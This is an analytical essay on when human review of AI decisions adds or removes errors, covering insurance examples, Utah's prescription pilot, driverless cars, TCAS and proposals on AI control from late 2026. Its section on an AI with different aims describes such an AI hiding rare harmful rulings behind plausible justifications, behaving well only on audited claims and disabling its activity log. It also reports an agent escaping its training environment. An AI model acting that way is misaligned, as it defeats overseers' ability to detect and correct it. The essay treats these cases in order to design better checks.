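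One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers fix more errors than they introduce. A company could teach its reviewers about automation bias without making them any better at resisting it.

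#### Automated decisions in data law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies and government bodies from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person still has the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

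Reviewing only the rulings that claimants contest takes far less time than reviewing them all. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 10,000 claimants contest their rulings each day, including 50 of the 100 whom the AI got wrong. Reviewing these takes about 17 hours, instead of 833 for all the claims. Because the AI was right in only 75% of the contested cases, the same reviewers correct 25 wrong rulings and overturn three correct ones. But claimants don't contest errors in their own favour, and some with a good case never ask for a review.

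But a company can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person in every decision, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer helps. Courts and regulators have tried to close this gap. Under EU guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

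The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. The act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Approving whatever appears on the screen shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, though it is hard for an outsider to prove how carefully an official looked.

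#### A person in the driverless car

Some rules require a person to be ready to take over a self-driving vehicle. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. When New York City first allowed Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to test there in 2025, a specialist had to sit behind the wheel. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead requires a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres or switch a vehicle off remotely.

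Critics of in-vehicle operators point to Waymo's safety record. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

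This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show what an operator would add, because neither study compared the same cars with and without one. An operator who rarely intervened wrongly might prevent a few more crashes, but would cost about as much as a taxi driver, which removes much of the reason for building the car. If the expense keeps driverless cars off the road, people will make those journeys with human drivers, who crash more often.

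An operator also has to stay alert while almost nothing happens. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

#### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

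Under a 12-month agreement (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the process. A patient pays $4, chooses from about 190 medicines and answers questions from Doctronic, a medical AI. For each group of medicines, the company's doctors review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it has gone. The AI then works alone and brings in a clinician only when its own rules require it.

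The pilot excludes controlled substances, pain medication, stimulants for attention disorders and injections, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, three times what the patient pays. But the move away from review has been slow. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to fully automate refills soon. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. It sends a doctor the requests that need more attention.

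Doctronic puts its agreement with human doctors at 97% and reports no adverse events. At launch, according to Deseret News (2026), it had claimed a 99% match with doctors' treatment plans, a different measure. For Legion's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement between doctors and the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, doctors check random samples each month.

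Reviewers' agreement with an AI is a poor measure of its accuracy once the AI is better than they are. If doctors rejected 2% of sound renewals, as the reviewers in the insurance example would, a flawless AI would average 98% agreement and normally fail the second test. Any AI would score 100% if the doctors approved everything without reading it. A high agreement rate could therefore mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive.

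Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) also warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

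The board argues that a renewal used to give a doctor a chance to notice something nobody had asked about. The agreement rate doesn't measure that benefit. But a doctor who approves a renewal on a screen, without talking to the patient, does little to assess them. The objection is therefore a better argument for regular appointments than for requiring a doctor's signature on every refill.

### The case against relying on a person

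The broadest criticism comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them relied on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do so reliably.

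Green's second complaint is that these policies help governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected. An agency can answer objections to a flawed system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any human oversight it plans works, and then submit the plan to public review.

Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that made serious mistakes, such as tools for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The argument about human ability applies at least as strongly to a better AI, whose errors are rarer and harder to spot. The argument about legitimacy is weaker for such an AI, since a system that is more accurate than officials doesn't need human approval to make it look acceptable. It can still be unfair or serve a goal that the public would reject.

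When an AI system fails, its human reviewer may be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. The flight's autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar emergency, and much of the public discussion blamed them.

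After the Uber crash, prosecutors similarly decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had designed a job that people are predictably bad at, watching a machine that almost never needed help.

A law can keep a person in the vehicle without making them take the blame for its mistakes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead. A rule for medical or insurance reviewers could do the same. It would remove one unfairness of mandatory review, but review would still add errors, delay and expense.

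The writer Cory Doctorow objects to how review changes the reviewer's work. He calls a person who serves as a machine's hands and eyes, at a pace the machine sets, a *reverse centaur*, because a centaur's human head directs its strong body. One of his examples is a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and has the rest approve an AI's readings faster than anyone could check them properly. When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist who approved the reading takes the blame.

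Doctorow doubts that the AI in such cases can do the job, so his argument isn't mainly about AI that outperforms people. His description still fits reviewers of a very accurate AI. Each of the insurer's 104 reviewers would see about 96 rulings a day, including an average of one wrong ruling, and might lose their job for missing it. Giving them more time would make the work more humane but increase delays and labour costs.

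### The reply that the AI is worse than it looks

Defenders of mandatory review can accept this arithmetic but reject the 99% figure. An AI's accuracy is usually measured on past cases or a prepared test. Once the AI is in use, the cases change, information is missing, and people ask different questions.

A well-known example is a model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that it could pick out which of two patients would develop sepsis 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported a figure of 63% for patients at Michigan Medicine. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. That model is much simpler than current AI, but Naam also found a large gap for recent agents when comparing test results with OpenAI's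 internal work.

A gap like this can reverse the result of the insurance example. Suppose the AI was right on 99% of last year's claims but is right on only 93% of this year's, perhaps because a storm has caused kinds of damage that were rare in earlier claims. The same reviewers now correct 350 errors a day and spoil 186 right rulings, so they prevent a net 164 wrong rulings instead of adding 148. At these rates, review helps whenever the AI's accuracy is below about 96%, so an insurer can't tell whether to keep its reviewers unless it knows which side of that figure its AI is on.

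Good average performance can also hide repeated failures in one kind of situation. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses with flashing lights. An attentive operator might have stopped a car from doing this. But the school district in Austin, Texas, documented many of the cases with cameras on its buses, and Waymo could then send a software fix to its whole fleet, while an operator would have corrected one car at a time.

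The reply is strongest when the AI is new or its cases have just changed, and weaker as a defence of reviewing everything indefinitely. The insurer could learn that accuracy had fallen to 93% by carefully auditing 500 random claims, without spending five minutes on each of the other 9,500. The same doubt also applies to human reviewers. Their correction and spoiling rates often come from short experiments with volunteers who know they are being tested, and a tired employee on the 90th claim of the day may do worse.

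Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that AI prescribing should have to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. Such standards would address much of the defenders' worry if they required testing on real patients that continued after approval. Green would ask for the same kind of evidence about the reviewers. Utah's thresholds for Legion provide only part of the evidence needed about either the AI or the reviewers, because they measure how often the doctors and the AI agree but not which was right when they disagreed.

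## When is a human check worth keeping even if it lowers accuracy?

Suppose careful audits confirm that the insurer's AI is right on 99% of claims and that mandatory human review lowers this to 97.5%. The insurer could still have good reasons to keep the review. An accuracy score counts every wrong ruling the same, whether someone loses $200 or dies as a result. It also leaves out who is accountable for a ruling and what happens when the AI system fails.

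### One disaster in a million rulings

Suppose the AI also decides when families may go home after a fire. Once in a million rulings, it clears a house that then collapses. The insurer estimates that a collapse costs $10 million and an ordinary wrong ruling costs $200. In ordinary cases, reviewers still correct half of the AI's wrong rulings and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct ones, but they recognise a dangerous house 80% of the time.

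| In a million rulings | No review | Review of every ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong rulings | 10,000 | 24,800 |
| Their cost | $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Expected cost of the collapse | $10.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Reviewers' pay at $40 an hour | none | $3.3 million |
| Total | $12.0 million | $10.3 million |

The reviewers more than double the number of wrong rulings but still save $1.7 million, because they usually stop the most harmful one.

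Review costs $6.3 million in added errors and pay, so it is worth keeping only if reviewers prevent at least 63% of collapses. If they caught only half, as they do with ordinary errors, the insurer would lose a net $1.3 million. In general, a check is worth keeping when qD > E, where D is the expected cost of disasters without the check, q is the share of that cost it prevents, and E is the check's own cost, including the errors it adds.

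Reaching 63% would be hard because people tend to miss rare targets. A million rulings take 100 working days, so each of the insurer's 104 reviewers would see such a house about once in 40 years.

Reviewers can also send families back into houses that then collapse. Suppose that for every dangerous house the AI wrongly clears, it correctly keeps families out of 100 other dangerous houses. Reviewers who overturned 2% of those correct rulings would send two families into danger for every one they might save. The insurer can avoid this by letting reviewers overrule the AI to keep a family out, but never to send one home. If a reviewer then overrules the AI by mistake, the family spends a few unnecessary nights in a hotel.

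Anyone can justify any check by imagining a large enough disaster, and the result here depends on guesses. If a collapse happened once in two million rulings, even reviewers who caught every one would cost more than they saved. But dangerous rulings often belong to a small group that people can identify in advance. If one ruling in 100 concerns a return home, reviewing only those for an hour each would cost the insurer $400,000 per million rulings. The reviewers would need to prevent only about 4% of collapses to break even.

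### Repeated faults and unfamiliar cases

An assessor who misreads a policy clause makes the mistake only in their own claims, while an AI repeats it in every claim with that clause. If 1% of 10,000 daily claims include the clause, the AI makes 100 wrong rulings a day, or 25,000 in a working year, all for customers with the same kind of policy. It could still be 99% accurate overall. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a human-AI team can also do well on average while failing one group of people.

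Different reviewers make different mistakes, so some would probably notice the misread clause. But each would see only about one affected claim a day and could easily take it for an isolated error. Someone has to compare cases to find the pattern, and a sample is enough. One software fix can then correct every later claim.

Unfamiliar conditions are a better reason to involve people, at least for a while. An AI may have to rule on a damage claim from a kind of chemical spill missing from its training data. A human assessor may notice that the claim is strange without knowing how to settle it. People aren't reliably better at deciding such cases, because their experience also comes from the past. An overworked assessor in an emergency may do worse than the AI.

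This suggests using people to recognise when conditions have changed rather than to check every case. Ferrario and colleagues count "do-not-use" triggers and rules for when an AI should decline to answer among the signs of a reliable system. An insurer might use such a trigger to send every claim from a flooded town to people until an audit shows that the AI handles those claims well.

### An AI with different aims

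Developers can't yet be sure that an AI is trying to do what they want. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister about this on 29 November 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors said they knew of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

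An accuracy score offers little protection against an AI with different aims, because its errors wouldn't be random. It could rule correctly on every ordinary claim and wrongly only where doing so served its aims. Such rulings could be too rare to affect its average accuracy and still cause most of the harm.

Unfortunately, these are also the errors a reviewer is least likely to catch. An AI more capable than the reviewer could write a convincing justification for each bad ruling. Amplified oversight may help, but the experiments so far give little evidence that people can judge arguments beyond their understanding.

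Human checks are more likely to work on actions that are suspicious whatever the explanation. If an AI that handles claims asks for control of the payment system or tries to switch off its own activity log, a person can refuse without understanding its reasoning. This is a reason to require human approval for a short list of actions, most of them unrelated to individual claims.

### Someone to answer, and someone to take over

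Someone who loses their home and then has their claim denied may want a person who can give reasons, listen to a reply, change the decision and take responsibility for it. This wish doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than an AI. Many people would feel it even more strongly about a prison sentence.

A reviewer with five minutes per claim doesn't give claimants much of this. At the insurer, 148 more people a day get a wrong ruling so that every letter can have a person's name on it. Most of them would probably prefer the right ruling and a way to reach someone with time to listen.

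Responsibility can also rest with whoever chose to use the AI. A government department told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". An insurer that must compensate people for its AI's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, whether or not an employee approved each decision. A society might still insist that a person decide criminal punishments and accept some loss of accuracy, which is defensible if people know how large the loss is.

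People may also need to take over when the AI fails, when its supplier withdraws it or when someone has to shut it down. A stop button is of little use to an organisation that can't work without the system. But at 50 minutes per unaided claim, the insurer's 104 reviewers could settle only about 1,000 of the day's 10,000 claims, so the insurer would need a plan for choosing the urgent ones.

Review also may not keep people able to do the work themselves. Approving finished rulings is different from investigating a fire, and the Polish colonoscopy study raised the possibility that even very experienced doctors get worse after working alongside AI. Assessors could practise on closed claims with known answers, as pilots practise emergencies in simulators. They would get feedback, and their mistakes wouldn't harm customers.

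### Checks that cover fewer cases

Under *selective review*, people check only some of the AI's outputs, such as those it is least sure of. Suppose the 500 claims the AI is least sure of contain 60 of the day's 100 errors. Reviewers correct 30 of those errors but change about nine of the 440 correct rulings to wrong ones. The review takes 42 hours and leaves about 79 wrong rulings for the day.

Selective review works because the AI is only 88% accurate on those 500 claims, well below the 96% accuracy above which these reviewers no longer help. On the other 9,500, it is 99.6% accurate. Reviewing those too would fix 20 wrong rulings but overturn 189 correct ones.

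The table applies the same reviewers' correction and spoiling rates to several ways of choosing which claims they review. The contested claims are the 200 a day from the earlier example, 50 of which the AI got wrong.

| Claims that people review | Hours a day | Errors corrected | Right rulings spoiled | Wrong rulings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All 10,000 | 833 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
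| 500 at random | 42 | 2 or 3 | 10 | 107 |
| 500 least certain | 42 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 200 that claimants contest | 17 | 25 | 3 | 78 |

Selective review depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. It misses the 40 errors the AI makes while fairly confident, and a fraudster would try to submit claims of that kind. The claims the AI is unsure about may also be hard for people, as Xu and colleagues found with test questions. But reviewers of those 500 claims would need to correct only 15% of the errors to break even.

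#### Audits

Random audits are worth keeping because they measure the AI's accuracy, even though the table shows that reviewing 500 random claims adds more errors than it removes. Auditors should take longer than five minutes, where possible use evidence the AI didn't have, and change a ruling only when they are sure.

A fault that affects 1% of claims will appear in 99% of samples of 500. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 will appear in only about 5% of them, so daily audits would need about 60 days to have a 95% chance of including it. Audits therefore find common faults quickly but often miss rare, disastrous ones. Even if careful auditors find no errors in 500 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong rulings a day.

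Random audits combine well with selective review because they include claims about which the AI is confident. But if the AI could predict which claims people would check, and behaved well only on those, the audit would mislead them. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing claims after the AI has ruled and giving no sign beforehand of which ones they will choose.

#### Limits, reversal and division of labour

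People can limit in advance what an AI may do. The insurer could block any payment above $50,000, and total payments above $2 million a day, until a person approves more. The daily total matters because a fraudster who learns the first limit will submit claims for $49,000. Such limits take no time on most claims and work even when nobody is paying attention. They protect only against harms that someone thought of, but the person setting them doesn't have to be better than the AI at judging claims.

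The power to reverse a decision is valuable when harm builds up slowly. An insurer can pay an underpaid claimant later, with interest, but it can't restore a demolished house. So it could delay demolitions by a week and make most payments immediately. A power to stop the whole system is useful only if someone notices that something is wrong, which still requires audits and complaints.

In the table, appeals correct almost as many errors as selective review, in less than half the time. But appeals depend on people knowing they have lost something. If an AI wrongly clears a patient's scan, the patient has no reason to appeal, so appeals suit insurance much better than medical screening.

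The insurer could also split the claims, giving some kinds entirely to people and the rest to the AI. Neither would override the other, and one person would be clearly responsible for each human ruling. But if people working alone are right 70% of the time, as the assessor was in the first example, they would make 150 errors on 500 ordinary claims, while the AI would make five. A split makes sense for kinds of claim that people judge better than the AI, or where claimants have a strong right to a human decision. If the aim is to keep assessors in practice, a split leads to almost as many errors as having them review every claim.

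### When pilots had to follow the machine

Aviation regulators faced a similar choice over the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses signals from nearby aircraft to detect when two are about to collide. It then issues instructions, called *resolution advisories*, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules and isn't AI in the modern sense, but regulators still had to decide whether people should override it in individual cases.

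On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, a controller told the Russian crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. The jet's onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, then instructed them to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated the order to descend, which may have confirmed their decision.

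The DHL crew received a TCAS instruction to descend and about two seconds later switched off the autopilot to follow it, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Both aircraft were now descending towards each other, and they collided 36 seconds after the instruction. All 71 people on board died. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 69 on the passenger plane and two on the cargo plane.

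The Russian crew hadn't broken a clear international rule. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that US regulations put TCAS ahead of the controller, but International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations left the priority unclear. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to controllers, which a crew could reasonably read as putting the controller first. The human failures also went beyond the controller's order. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators aimed their widest criticism at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, including its controller training and safety management.

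There had been a warning in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright. In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

In its *Investigation Report* (2004), the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, argues against letting crews use their own judgement to choose between TCAS and the controller. It argues that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and comply. Each crew's safe direction depends on the other crew going the opposite way, so a crew that overrides TCAS for sensible reasons can cause a collision with a crew that did everything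 right.

#### The authority people kept

Pilots lost the choice between the controller and TCAS, but they kept other powers:

- The crew still fly the manoeuvre, although Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode that can fly it for them and that they can disconnect.
- They may refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of high ground take priority.
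- They tell the controller what they are doing, and the controller resumes responsibility for separating the aircraft once the conflict is over.
- Regulators decide when TCAS has priority, and investigators can recommend that they change the rule.

FlightGlobal quotes the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describing the collision-avoidance system TCAS as a "semi-automatic system" and a "last line of defence". Controllers still ordinarily keep aircraft apart, and TCAS takes priority for less than a minute when that has failed. So people kept authority over the system and nearly all of the flight by giving up one decision in advance.

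The precedent is strong where time is short, the machine's task is narrow and several people must coordinate. It is weaker in insurance or medicine, where there are often hours to get a second opinion and one person's override doesn't endanger someone else who relied on the machine.

A later failure shows why pilots need some power to switch a system off. In 2018 and 2019, software on two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that the software was using, and landed safely. Both cases support deciding beforehand when people should follow a system and when they should disable it, and training them for each.

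### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

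- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. The AI Security Institute explained the urgency in its letter. It found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

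On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable *superintelligence*, or AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Such limits had already come up as a new subject of debate at an October conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders, according to *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026).

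According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gave every word that came next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity. Developers can compare models with this one number as long as they use the same text and measure it in the same way. But perplexity doesn't show whether people can monitor a model. A model with fairly high perplexity that hides what it is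 doing might be harder to monitor than a better one that keeps clear records.

The proposal sets no initial limit, names no one to check compliance and includes no penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy, though brief, way of saying that "there are no limits". This is a fair description of the current text, because limits that can always be moved may not restrain anyone if there is no independent judge. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could still be a real limit if someone other than the developer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

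Dario Amodei made more specific commitments for Anthropic the same day (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

#### Does control require reviewing single decisions?

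None of these proposals requires a person to approve every AI output. Burnham wants people to be able to notice a failure and step in. Altman and Brockman want developers to show that safeguards work before they build something more capable. An insurer could let its AI decide most claims alone and still meet both demands with audits, limits and a tested way to shut the system down.

People can approve an AI's rulings one by one even after they have lost all control over it. A reviewer who approves 96 rulings a day may have no power to change the AI's instructions, reduce its access or replace it. Those powers may belong to managers who never read an ordinary ruling. OpenAI used such a power in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment, according to the company's own account in Constantin's article.

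But people can't control a system if they know nothing about its individual decisions. They have to examine enough decisions to learn how the system behaves and whether it is doing what they want, which is far fewer than all of them. Altman and Brockman make the ability to monitor models a condition of progress, and that ability depends on examining some decisions.

A few decisions deserve human approval every time because they could leave people unable to intervene later. They include giving an AI access to weapons or bank accounts, letting it change its own permissions, and using it to build a successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers one of these. These decisions are rare enough that reviewers could spend days on each. A reviewer with days to investigate, help from other AIs, and the power only to delay or refuse is much more likely to be useful than one with five minutes and 95 more rulings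 to approve.

### Complementarity as evidence

A regulator deciding whether an insurer should keep its reviewers might look first at whether the human-AI team scores higher than the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is more useful as evidence that a way of working is reliable than as a score to maximise. They are interested in when people such as patients, students and regulators have good reason to accept a decision they didn't make but have to live with.

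Ferrario and colleagues draw on *computational reliabilism*, a philosophical theory that says someone is justified in accepting a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives good results for that kind of task. They treat the person and the AI as a single process. Evidence that this process is reliable can come from the team's performance, from how well its methods fit the standards of the field, and from the institutions that train users, monitor results and assign responsibility. A record of complementarity is evidence about performance, and suggests that either partner alone would have been less reliable.

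A team can be reliable without a record of complementarity. If an AI never made a mistake, a person who always accepted its answers would be part of a reliable process, even though they couldn't improve on the AI. Complementarity also isn't enough to make a team reliable, because the team may depend on an untrained user who happened to do well. It matters most when the gain is large enough to be useful, persists when the cases change or the AI is updated, and doesn't demand too much of the people involved.

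This is a better way to use the evidence than relying on one score, but it doesn't always justify keeping human reviewers. An AI with an excellent record in independent audits could be more reliable alone than with people who often make its answers worse. The evidence also goes out of date as the AI improves.

To keep the evidence current, an insurer would have to record the AI's ruling, the reviewer's own ruling and the final one, and later establish which was right. It should do this separately for each kind of claim. It might find that reviewers make rulings on broken phones worse and rulings on fire-damaged houses safer. It should then stop reviewing the phone claims and spend that time on the house claims.
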